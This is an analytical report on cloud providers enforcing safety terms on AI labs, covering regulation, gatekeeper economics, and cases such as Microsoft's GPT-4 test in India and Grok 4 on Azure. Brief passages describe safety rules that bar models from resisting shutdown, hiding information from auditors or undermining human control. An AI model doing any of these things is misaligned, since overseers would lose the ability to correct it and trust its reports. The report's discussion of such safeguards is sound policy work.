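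When the bureau formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, it also removed export controls on certain model weights. No one had ever enforced these controls, but they were one of the few American measures meant to protect the weights themselves. The remaining controls cover who uses the chips and how many they use, so an American developer that left its weights unencrypted or skipped an evaluation would not breach the November rule.

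### The European Union regulates the developer

The EU's AI Act regulates AI developers directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met the threshold or will meet it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

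These duties apply to whoever puts a model on the European market, including American developers, no matter where the model was trained. Google has the same obligations for a Gemini model trained in its own data centre as Anthropic has for a Claude model trained on rented machines. The Act generally does not cover models that a company never releases, including those it uses only inside its own lab.

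The AI Act does not require cloud providers to verify their customers or confirm that those customers have done their evaluations. NIS2, a separate directive on network security, requires cloud providers to manage cyber risks to their own services. Europe has the broadest safety duties of the laws compared here but gives cloud providers no part in enforcing them. A provider could add a check by asking for the evaluation that the developer already has to perform.

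### Microsoft's December 2026 proposal

Microsoft has supported customer checks since 2023. In May 2023 it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which borrowed the idea from banking and called for licensed data centres for the most capable models. Under its proposal, developers and operators would know which cloud a powerful model ran on, who was using it and what content it had created. In July 2023 Microsoft voluntarily committed to support an expanded know-your-customer (KYC) concept for AI. Until a rule was in place, this commitment left Microsoft free to decide how far to check its own customers.

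On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed the call. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) describes a plan for the US government to require major American clouds to screen customers that develop AI and report questionable behaviour. The accompanying paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), proposes checks on anyone who obtains "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk AI capabilities. Providers would establish who ultimately controls that access, then watch for signs of serious misuse, evasion of the rules or a compromised account.

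Microsoft also wants governments to agree on a common minimum for customer checks. Countries would use the same triggers for closer checks and set basic standards for verifying customers and their owners, monitoring them, keeping records and exchanging information. If enough countries adopted the minimum, it would address Egan and Heim's concern about customers who rent abroad. Identity checks would become more uniform across clouds, but clouds would not have to apply the same safety practices.

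The proposal would exempt customers who rent less than frontier-scale compute and do not seek high-risk capabilities. That probably includes most businesses that use a cloud for ordinary work. If the duty applied only to major clouds, as The News International's account suggests, smaller providers would be exempt too. Which customers are exempt depends largely on the definition of "frontier-scale", and Microsoft's executive summary gives no figure for it.

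Microsoft's own labs are not customers in the usual sense, so customer checks alone would probably not cover them either. Another part of the plan could. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Smith asked for a law requiring safety tests of the most advanced models. Microsoft wants governments to test "frontier-defining" models before release. Since Microsoft's own labs trail the leaders, these tests might apply to its competitors and partners first.

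The table compares the rules and proposals, with separate columns for an affiliated lab that rents compute as a customer and one that works on its owner's machines.

| Measure | Status | American developers | Affiliated labs that rent | A company's own compute | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Apparently unfinished | No | Only foreign ones | No | Identity, plus reports on large training runs |
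| SB 1047's cluster duties | Vetoed | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Identity, purpose and ability to shut down |
| November 2026 export rule | In force | No | Only those based in, or owned from, listed countries | Not an American company's | Headquarters, ownership and amount of compute |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, if they sell in the EU | Yes | Yes | Safety practice and security, with duties on the developer |
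| Microsoft's KYC proposal | Proposed | Apparently yes | Apparently yes | Probably not | Identity, control and signs of misuse |

### Who gains from rules that bind every cloud?

An integrated cloud has a reason to want compulsory checks. If Microsoft alone demanded ownership records, a secretive developer could rent chips from a competitor instead, and Microsoft would lose the sale. A law binding every cloud would remove the competitor's advantage. It would also legally protect clouds that report a customer to the government, since reporting might otherwise breach their promises of confidentiality.

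Microsoft may have another commercial reason. Smith presented the checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Once someone downloads such a model, its developer can't cut them off, but a cloud can still refuse them the chips to run it. The News International notes that open-weight models also spread demand for computing beyond a few large labs. If governments decided not to restrict these models because of customer checks, clouds would keep that business.

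Critics see the campaign as an attempt to burden competitors. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, argues that it looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small companies more. In an invented example, a compliance team that costs $10 million a year would take 0.01 percent of revenue at a cloud provider with $100 billion in annual revenue, and 5 percent at one with $200 million.

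The burden on cloud providers depends largely on how legislators write the threshold for customer checks. The January 2024 proposal would have made every American infrastructure provider determine whether each customer was American or foreign, which is expensive for a company with thousands of small accounts. Under a rule limited to frontier-scale customers, a small cloud with no such customers would have little to do. A neocloud with three could check them with a small team, and it may already have to give their names to Nvidia. Continuous monitoring would cost more than the initial identity check.

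Exempting small clouds would answer the complaint about rivals, but it would also let developers avoid the checks, because a medium-sized provider could supply enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A threshold based on how much compute each customer uses would prevent this and still exempt small clouds whose customers all use little.

Customer checks also put neutral clouds at a disadvantage, whatever their size. All of CoreWeave's compute goes to outside customers, so every frontier-scale user of its machines would face a check, while Google could train Gemini on its own machines without producing a customer record. Legislators could correct this by making companies file the same records for their own large training runs, as Heim and colleagues recommend for in-house compute. Integrated clouds would then have to file records for both their customers' runs and their own, so their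 support for the rule would be better evidence that they want equal treatment.

A law could also restore powers that a cloud has given up by contract, since CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows suspension when a regulator's binding demand requires it. Microsoft's paper proposes legislation that would, as a later step, let governments restrict a developer's access to computing power. An order under such a law would let CoreWeave cut off its largest customers without breaching its contracts, though the government would decide when.

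## When does a cloud gain by enforcing its terms?

When no law requires enforcement, a cloud gains by enforcing a safety term only if the losses it avoids outweigh the business it risks. Enforcement will often not be worthwhile for a neutral cloud with a few large customers while its competitors are more lenient. An integrated cloud has an extra reason to be strict with its lab's rivals, but also a reason to be lenient with its own lab unless an incident there would cost the parent company a great deal. These predictions come from economic theory, and for AI, nobody has measured the quantities they depend on.

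### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented a wrong they did not commit. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts, and a cloud provider can refuse to supply chips.

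Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper:

- Practicable penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer directly.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could go.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

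Clouds can withhold something that labs need. They can cheaply detect a forbidden network connection, but not a weak evaluation. They have most trouble preventing violations reliably, because a lab may have other suppliers. Kraakman (1998) wrote in a later review, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that whether gatekeepers can stop intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest ones. A lab that moves to a more lenient cloud would be doing this, but Kraakman was writing about legal wrongs, and skipping an evaluation may be legal.

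Kraakman also distinguished between bouncers, chaperones and whistleblowers. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, which is roughly what a cloud does when it checks ownership. A chaperone uses a close, continuing relationship to monitor and influence a client. A cloud would need to be a chaperone to judge whether a lab had tested its model properly, but it usually knows much less about a lab's work than an accountant knows about a client's books. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, as banks do when they report suspicious payments.

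### A neutral cloud's decision

*Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) describes the traditional model, in which a gatekeeper stops misconduct if it expects to lose more from liability or a damaged reputation than it earns in fees. An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to a cloud.

Suppose a safety term would cost a lab 100, mostly in testing and delay. Enforcing it would cut the cloud's expected loss from an incident (the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost to the cloud) by 30. The cloud earns 200 in profit from the lab, and the lab has a 25 percent chance of leaving if the cloud enforces the term.

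A neutral cloud expects to lose 50 by enforcing the term, because there is a 25 percent chance that the lab leaves and the cloud loses 200. It would gain only 30, so it does not enforce. If every cloud has the same term, the lab has fewer places to go, and the chance of its leaving might fall to 5 percent. The expected loss is then 10, so the cloud enforces. It breaks even at a 15 percent chance of the lab leaving.

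Common terms might still not last, because a cloud could gain by dropping them. A cloud that dropped the term would save 10 and give up 30, leaving it 20 worse off with its existing customer. But if it then had a 25 percent chance of attracting another cloud's lab, also worth 200, it would expect to gain 50. The cloud would gain overall unless the new customer brought more than 30 in expected losses. The remaining clouds would again face a competitor without the term, so they would need some way to stop one another from dropping it.

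A shortage of chips makes enforcement cheaper. If the cloud could replace the departing lab with a customer worth 120, it would lose only 80. A 25 percent chance of losing 80 is an expected loss of 20, so the cloud would enforce its terms even if its competitors did not. The lab would also struggle to find machines elsewhere, as it would have in late 2026. When chips are plentiful, the lab can leave more easily and the cloud has a harder time replacing it.

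### Large and small customers

A neutral cloud can have good reason to treat its customers unequally. Suppose it also serves a small lab worth 40 in profit, and enforcing the term against that lab would prevent the same expected loss of 30. If the small lab has a 25 percent chance of leaving in response, enforcement carries an expected loss of 10 in profit, so the cloud enforces the term against the small lab while excusing the large one.

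The problem gets worse when one customer provides most of a cloud's revenue, as OpenAI may for Oracle's AI business. If losing that customer made the cloud default on its loans, at a further cost of 500, the total loss would be 700. Even a 5 percent chance of losing 700 is an expected loss of 35, more than the 30 gained by enforcing. Common terms would then not be enough to make the cloud enforce them.

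In *Price Discrimination in Input Markets*, Inderst and Valletti modelled a supplier whose customers could turn to alternatives, and found that more efficient customers got lower prices. The model does not cover safety terms, but by analogy, a lab with good alternatives might get looser ones. Inderst and Valletti also found that uniform pricing could weaken firms' incentives to cut their costs. Uniform safety terms might similarly weaken labs' incentives to be careful if they stopped clouds from rewarding unusually careful labs with lighter checks.

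### How much of the harm reaches the cloud

The saving of 30 depends on how much an incident would cost the cloud. Suppose the term reduces the chance of an incident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and an incident would cost the cloud 3,000. The saving is 1 percent of 3,000, or 30. But if the cloud is worth only 800, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount and the saving falls to 8. The cloud would then not enforce the term even if the chance of the lab leaving were only 5 percent, because its expected loss of 10 would exceed the saving.

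Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested, which encourages excessive risk because companies can avoid paying for all the harm they cause. A young neocloud with large debts has much less to lose than Alphabet or Microsoft, so the threat of a lawsuit may do less to make it careful.

A contract can also shift the cost away from the cloud. Kraakman, reviewing research on employers' liability for their employees, notes that it matters little which party the law holds liable if both can pay and can easily agree on who bears the cost. OpenAI's indemnity to CoreWeave works this way, but only while OpenAI can pay, so CoreWeave would still be exposed to a disaster large enough to bankrupt OpenAI.

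Legislators could make clouds more careful by holding them liable for their customers' incidents, but a badly designed rule might discourage clouds from checking on their customers. Kraakman cites research by Jennifer Arlen, who showed that when an employer is liable regardless of fault, monitoring its staff can backfire, because it prevents some misconduct but also uncovers evidence that others can use against the employer. Similarly, a cloud that read a lab's safety report might prevent an incident, or it might create proof that it had known of the danger.

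Such a rule also makes threats less believable. Kraakman and Arlen argued that once misconduct has occurred, investigating it may bring an employer only expense and legal risk, so employees may doubt that the employer will investigate. A lab could likewise doubt a cloud's threat to suspend it. One remedy is to make the cloud liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps, such as obtaining the evaluation report and acting on a failed test. The cloud could then avoid liability by carrying out its threats.

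The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators?* proposes a similar duty for online platforms, which US law broadly shields from liability for their users' content. Under the proposal, a platform that followed certified standards could usually get a lawsuit dismissed early. Applying this to cloud providers would require standards for checking labs, and a provider that met them would know in advance that it was protected.

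*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that lawmakers can justify gatekeeper liability only where, combined with liability for the wrongdoers themselves, it deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives. For AI, the obvious alternative is to hold only the lab liable. Making the cloud liable too helps most when the lab could not pay for the harm or when the cloud can cheaply detect something a regulator would miss.

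Regulators could also dictate some of the contract's terms. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes rules that require firms to reserve the right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and to pressure or punish any that break the law. A rule like this would stop a large lab from negotiating a contract that denies the cloud the power to inspect or suspend it. Van Loo warns that a poorly designed version would give the enforcing firms authority with little accountability.

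### Raising rivals' costs

A cloud with its own AI lab can profit from a safety term in a way that a neutral cloud cannot, because the term may hold back the lab's competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A supplier can do it without changing its price, by giving competitors worse service or delaying them.

*The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) models a monopolist that sells an essential input to companies competing with its own subsidiary. The main example is a local telephone company that sold connections to long-distance companies and wanted to enter their business. In the model, the subsidiary and its rivals pay the same price for the input, but the monopolist can impose an extra cost on the rivals, from which it earns no revenue.

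When the monopolist raises rivals' costs, it sells less of the input because the rivals produce less. But its subsidiary earns more on each sale, because the price of the final product rises, and also takes some of the rivals' sales. Economides proved that, under his assumptions, these two gains always exceed the loss, so the monopolist keeps raising its rivals' costs until they go out of business.

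His formulas can be applied to a monopoly cloud whose customers are its own lab and one rival lab. In this second invented example, the cloud charges 20 per unit of compute, a lab needs one unit of compute for each unit of AI service it sells, and there are no other costs at first. The price of the service is 100 minus the total number of units sold. A safety term then adds 15 to the cost of each unit.

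| Who bears the term | Cloud's profit on compute | Own lab's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Only the rival lab | 1,100 | 1,125 | 2,225 |
| Both labs | 1,000 | 525 | 1,525 |

The parent company earns the most when only the rival has to follow the term, and the least when the term applies equally to the rival and the parent's own subsidiary. The last row illustrates another of Economides' results, that the monopolist does not gain by raising costs for the whole industry, including its own subsidiary. His model leaves out any benefit from preventing accidents, and that benefit could change the parent's choice.

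Economides found the same incentive when the subsidiary was less efficient than its rivals. With his simplest demand curve, the monopolist was sure to gain if it raised rivals' costs by more than twice its subsidiary's cost disadvantage, provided the rivals could stay in business with costs that much higher. So an integrated cloud like Microsoft, whose own lab trails the leaders, could still gain by holding them back. If its terms burdened them only slightly, though, the gain might not make up for the lost sales of compute.

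Other economists disagreed. According to Economides, David Sibley and Dennis Weisman concluded in 1995 that a local telephone company entering the long-distance market would have no incentive to raise its rivals' costs, even if it kept its local monopoly. The dispute matters for clouds because a cloud's parent company may give up a lot of compute revenue to help its own lab only a little.

Economides also assumes that rivals have nowhere else to buy the input. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another and with neutral clouds, so a lab facing an unfair burden could leave when its contract allowed. His conclusion that the supplier will drive every rival out of business does not apply to today's clouds. A cloud's incentive to burden rival labs is strongest when capacity is scarce or a lab has adapted its software to one company's chips.

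### An integrated cloud's decision

Suppose the cloud in the first example is integrated, and weakening a rival lab is worth a further 40 to the cloud's parent company. Enforcing the term then brings the parent 70 in total, against an expected loss of 50 from the chance that the rival leaves, so the cloud enforces it. A neutral cloud serving the same lab would gain only 30, so it would not enforce the term.

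The parent loses no customer by enforcing the term on its own lab, because the lab won't move to a competing cloud. But the parent bears the lab's full cost of 100. It is better off relaxing the term if enforcement reduces its expected loss by 90, and better off enforcing it if an incident would be damaging enough to raise that reduction to 120.

| Cloud and customer | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
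|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral cloud, competitors have no such term | 30 | 50 | Relax |
| Neutral cloud, every cloud has the term | 30 | 10 | Enforce |
| Integrated cloud, rival lab | 70 | 50 | Enforce |
| Integrated cloud, own lab | 90 | 100 | Relax |
| Integrated cloud, own lab with greater exposure | 120 | 100 | Enforce |

An integrated cloud might also impose terms that do nothing for safety. If a term prevented no incidents but gave the parent 40 by slowing a rival, the cloud would gain whenever the rival had less than a 20 percent chance of leaving. A neutral cloud would gain nothing from it. Strictness towards rivals is therefore poor evidence that an integrated cloud takes safety seriously, and regulators would need to check whether each term reduces risk.

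An integrated cloud that charged every lab the same fees would still favor its own. Economides points out that when a company charges its own subsidiary the same price as everyone else, the payment stays inside the company. Similarly, if Google's cloud fined labs for skipping an evaluation, an outside lab would lose money, but a fine on Google's own lab would go to another part of Alphabet.

Cloud companies own only part of many affiliated labs, so they bear only part of the cost to those labs. A cloud company with a 14 percent stake in a lab, roughly what Alphabet held in Anthropic in 2025, would bear 14 of the lab's cost of 100. A 25 percent chance of losing the lab as a customer would add another 50. Suppose 30 of the 90 in avoided losses goes to the cloud as supplier and the other 60 to the lab's owners. The company would gain 30 plus 14 percent of 60, or about 38, against a cost of 64,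 so it would relax the term, much as a neutral cloud would.

The cloud provider might also have a lab that competes with the one it part-owns, as Google does. If slowing Anthropic benefited Gemini by 40, Google's gain from enforcing would rise to about 78, so it would enforce. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a minority stake whether the cloud provider will favour the lab or burden it.

### Could owning a lab make the parent more careful?

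A parent company can see far more of its lab than an outside cloud can. It can read the code, question the researchers and check whether an evaluation was any good. It can also order a delay without worrying that the lab will move to another provider.

Alphabet also has more to lose if Gemini causes a serious accident. It could face lawsuits, lose users in its other businesses and see the value of its lab fall. A neutral cloud that had only rented out the chips would probably lose less. Kraakman reviews a similar argument for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. An employer that can monitor its staff and must pay for the damage they do will control them more carefully, and it may be better than a court at finding and disciplining whoever was at fault. A parent company and its lab are not quite employer and employee, but the same reasoning applies if the parent has real control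 over the lab and cannot avoid paying for the damage.

That last condition may fail. If the lab is a separate company, limited liability may cap the parent's legal losses at what it invested. Even a parent that pays everything it legally owes will not bear all the harm to the public. In the example, preventing an incident at the lab might save outsiders 1,000 on average but save the parent only 90, so the parent would still relax a term that cost it 100.

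Competition can also make delay more expensive. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a month's delay might cost the lab 150 instead of 100. The parent would then relax the term even if enforcing it would avoid 120 in losses.

Much depends on who decides to release a model. Kraakman discusses research by Arlen and William Carney, which found that making a company liable for fraud by its senior managers may do little when the people who are supposed to supervise are the ones committing it. Releasing a model is usually lawful, but the problem of supervision is similar. If Alphabet's executives want Gemini released quickly, Google Cloud's compliance staff cannot easily overrule them.

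Even cloud staff who try to be fair may judge their own company's lab too kindly. Laby draws on psychology to argue that gatekeepers who serve a client's goals, such as lawyers, are more prone to unconscious bias than those meant to be independent, such as auditors. By that reasoning, an outside auditor would be a better judge of an affiliated lab than the parent company's cloud division. A neutral cloud that depended on one lab for its survival might be little better than that division, since its staff would also want the lab to succeed.

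A company that owns both a cloud and an AI lab may manage safety through the lab's own safety team, without adding safety terms to the cloud's contract. Google, for example, could require strict evaluations of Gemini without Google Cloud enforcing any safety terms against it. An investigator comparing Google's treatment of Gemini with its treatment of outside labs would need to see Google's internal rules as well as its cloud contracts.

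## Have integrated clouds been easier on their own labs?

No public case shows an integrated cloud enforcing a safety term against an outside developer while excusing its own lab. Microsoft reportedly tested an OpenAI model on the public without the safety approval the two companies had agreed to require, but no outside lab needed that approval. In 2025, Microsoft held back a rival's model after safety tests that it also ran on OpenAI's models. On paper, Microsoft, Google and Amazon ask more of their own models than of developers who rent their machines, though each company judges its own compliance.

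### What would count as proof

Proving favouritism would require comparing how one cloud applied the same safety term to an affiliated lab and an unaffiliated one. Suppose Google Cloud required an outside evaluation before hosting any new model. If it hosted an unevaluated Gemini model but refused an unevaluated Mistral model, it would be favouring its own lab. Hosting only Gemini would be equal treatment if Gemini had passed the evaluation and Mistral's model had failed.

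An observer would therefore need to know the wording of the term, what each lab did and how the cloud responded. Competition authorities could try this comparison for Apple's privacy rule because Apple's apps and other companies' apps run on the same phones. A cloud's contracts and internal approvals are much harder to see.

Cloud providers' investments in AI developers also leave few outside developers to compare with. Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The clearest outsiders on its cloud are smaller or foreign developers and xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes Grok.

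### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit and dated its procedures to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff recorded the risks they had found and the tests they had run. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of each product that used the model.

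The board is the best-documented safety arrangement between an integrated cloud and a frontier lab. It reviewed GPT-4, which powered the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before any such review and without the safety board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

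Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did. In 2023 a spokesperson had told Semafor that Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft changed the model during the tests. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the troublesome chatbot months before its wider launch, but GPT-4 may not have produced every strange reply they received.

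If the New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft, which had both a cloud and a stake in a lab, skipped a safety check that it had helped design. But the test was for Microsoft's own search engine, and the lab had objected to it, so the episode is better evidence that commercial pressure can override safety rules inside an integrated company than that a cloud is lenient about its lab's use of compute. It also doesn't show how Microsoft would have treated an outside developer, because no other developer had a joint board with it.

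The missing approval may have an innocent explanation. The team may have thought a small trial did not count as a release, or the board's procedures may not yet have reached everyone who worked on Bing. Neither possibility explains why Microsoft would go ahead after OpenAI had advised against it. Hilton's remark also suggests that OpenAI did little to enforce the rule once it knew.

### Grok 4 on Azure

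In 2025 Microsoft was stricter with xAI, an outside developer. According to Verdict (2025), it had begun offering xAI's Grok models on the same terms as OpenAI's through Azure AI Foundry, its online catalogue of models. These may have been commercial terms, such as billing and support, since Verdict does not describe any conditions on how xAI trained or tested its models.

Microsoft was more cautious with the next version, Grok 4. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft limited the model to a private preview for selected customers. Microsoft's red team, which tries to make models misbehave, had reported "ugly" safety findings. Microsoft also had a public reason for caution, because Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X in July.

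Microsoft, by contrast, put OpenAI's GPT-5 on Azure on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched it, and said that its own red team had found the model had a strong safety profile. The two labs appear to have faced the same kind of test at about the same time, and only the affiliated lab's model went straight on general sale. This is the closest the record comes to a proper comparison. If the test results differed as much as Microsoft's statements imply, Microsoft held both labs to the same standard.

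Outsiders have to trust Microsoft on that point because they cannot compare the two sets of results in full or see what result a model needed for general release. If Microsoft had wanted to protect OpenAI, it could have judged Grok more harshly without anyone outside noticing.

Microsoft's handling of DeepSeek makes that explanation less likely. Çıtak reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had sped up the testing and release of DeepSeek's R1 earlier in the year. Microsoft put R1 on Azure nine days after DeepSeek published it, although DeepSeek was an outsider and its model competed with OpenAI's. Many customers wanted R1, so Microsoft's caution may depend more on demand and the risk of embarrassment than on who owns the lab.

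The restriction also had a limited effect on xAI, delaying only one of its sales channels. Microsoft added Grok 4 to its public catalogue in late September, but xAI was already selling the model through its own app and API. Microsoft had no power over the training run because xAI had trained Grok 4 in its own data centre.

### Safety rankings and filters for hosted models

Microsoft has applied some measures to both affiliated and outside models. In June 2025 it announced a safety ranking for the models in its catalogue, which it already ranked by quality, cost and speed. According to Verdict, the safety ranking draws on two tests. ToxiGen checks models for veiled forms of hate speech, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from the Center for AI Safety, assesses how far a model could be misused for harm.

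Both tests are public, so another company can repeat them and check Microsoft's scores. That makes it harder for Microsoft to favour OpenAI in the scoring, though it could still favour a lab through its choice of tests. The ranking only informs buyers. A developer with a poor score does not break any term, and a lab that only rents Azure machines is not ranked.

Microsoft's 2023 paper gives an earlier example of equal treatment. Microsoft applied Azure's content filters to OpenAI's models and, by default, to Llama 2, from OpenAI's competitor Meta. The filters restrict what customers can do with a finished model, and they didn't require either lab to change how it trained its models.

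The rules for customers may still vary by model. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), which lists the policies that company must follow, places OpenAI's models on Azure under Microsoft's code of conduct and Claude under Anthropic's own policy. One customer's list is weak evidence of what Azure's contracts require. If the list is right, Anthropic may simply have preferred to set the rules for its own model, as Grok's developer does.

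### Which rules bind Microsoft's own models?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, governs the frontier models that Microsoft develops itself. It tracks five dangerous capabilities:

- helping to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping to carry out major cyberattacks
- completing expert work without supervision
- undermining human control
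- manipulating people on a large scale

Microsoft screens any model that counts as frontier under the laws of the European Union, California or New York. It does so during training, after training and before release, and at least every six months. If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it more closely and rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company promises to release the model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, and to pause development if it cannot reduce a risk enough. It is still working out how to test models for manipulation and loss of control, and what level of either risk to accept.

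Under the framework, Microsoft has to screen another company's model on its cloud only after substantial fine-tuning, meaning further training that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 960 chips running for 100 days at the chip speed assumed earlier for training runs. The framework would therefore not cover a model that OpenAI trained on Azure and Microsoft sold unchanged, though other Microsoft reviews might.

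Microsoft's written rules are therefore stricter for its own lab than for its tenants, since its published terms for tenants do not require a developer to evaluate a model. But Microsoft executives make the final decision to release a Microsoft model, and the company brings in outside evaluators when its own experts, who are independent of the development team, consider it appropriate. Microsoft's lab has to satisfy its parent, rather than another company as an outside lab bound by a contract would.

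A broader internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft develops and deploys. Some of those products contain other companies' models, so Microsoft can check a hosted model as part of a product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These totals do not separate products built on Microsoft's models from those built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so they do not show whether one group faced easier reviews.

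In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for MAI, the family of models its own lab develops. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must never resist shutdown or hide information from human auditors, and it must abandon a task if completing it would require seriously violating the code.

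In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Hennis (2026) found from the draft's glossary that the code does not extend to other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. This is because Microsoft can train its own models to follow the code but cannot retrain Claude or Grok, and several other labs have written similar documents for their own models. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when the draft was published, so the code's stricter treatment of Microsoft's models was still a plan.

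| Microsoft rule | Its own models | Other labs' models in its catalogue | Models that labs run on rented Azure machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Only after substantial fine-tuning by Microsoft | No |
| Draft code of conduct for MAI | From 2027, if adopted | No | No |
| Responsible AI Standard | Yes | When they are part of a Microsoft product | Apparently not |
| Safety ranking | If listed in the catalogue | Yes | No |

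Microsoft now has more reason to favour its own lab than it had when it relied on OpenAI for frontier models. The Next Web (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had begun replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some product features. The two labs' models still did most of the work in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If Microsoft's models take over more of that work, Microsoft will be competing for the same business as the labs whose models it tests and sells.

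### Google's and Amazon's frameworks

Google and Amazon follow a similar pattern. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels" in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, Google reviews the evidence that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases such a model.

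In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, Amazon promised not to release any of its models that exceed set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research unless suitable safeguards are in place. Amazon applied the framework to Nova Premier, then its most capable model, and used outside specialists for part of the work.

Google's and Amazon's frameworks don't cover models that outside developers train on rented machines, and their general cloud terms don't require those developers to run evaluations. So Anthropic has no published duty to either company that matches what they promise for their own models, Gemini and Nova, though their private contracts with Anthropic may contain one.

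The difference arose innocently from voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, which sixteen companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made to governments in May 2024. They made these commitments as AI developers, and each wrote rules for the models it controlled. A cloud provider could reasonably expect a frontier lab using its machines to have its own framework, and may have seen no need to add another.

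A company can also change its own framework without asking anyone outside, whereas the other party to a contract has a right to object to a change in its terms. Google's stricter written rules for Gemini may therefore be easier to relax than a looser rule it had agreed with Anthropic.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, its summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. By then cloud customers could already use a preview. Google replied to critics that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. The delay would show that Google Cloud favoured Google's own lab only if it required a model card from outside developers before offering their models, and no public evidence shows that it does.

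Amazon's record offers even less to compare. AWS's Responsible AI Policy restricts customers, whether they use Nova or Claude, but not the labs that develop those models. No public report describes Amazon waiving a safety check for Nova or imposing one on Anthropic.

### Does Anthropic's security standard cover its hosts?

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop competing models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that this arrangement meant Anthropic was probably failing to meet its own security standard.

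Under the standard, known as ASL-3, Anthropic promised protection against several kinds of thief, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that such a team could work for one of the cloud providers. If a senior executive approved, it could get physical access to the machines running Claude, and a skilled team with that access could probably extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic's security could be no better than that of the companies hosting its models.

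The standard also excluded some attackers, including "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined by their access, or ability to get access, to the systems that process the weights. It did cover espionage teams from other companies, so whether Anthropic promised to stop a cloud's engineers depends on which of the two groups they belong to.

Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Outsiders cannot tell from his answer whether the protections would work against a cloud's own staff, which was Habryka's main concern.

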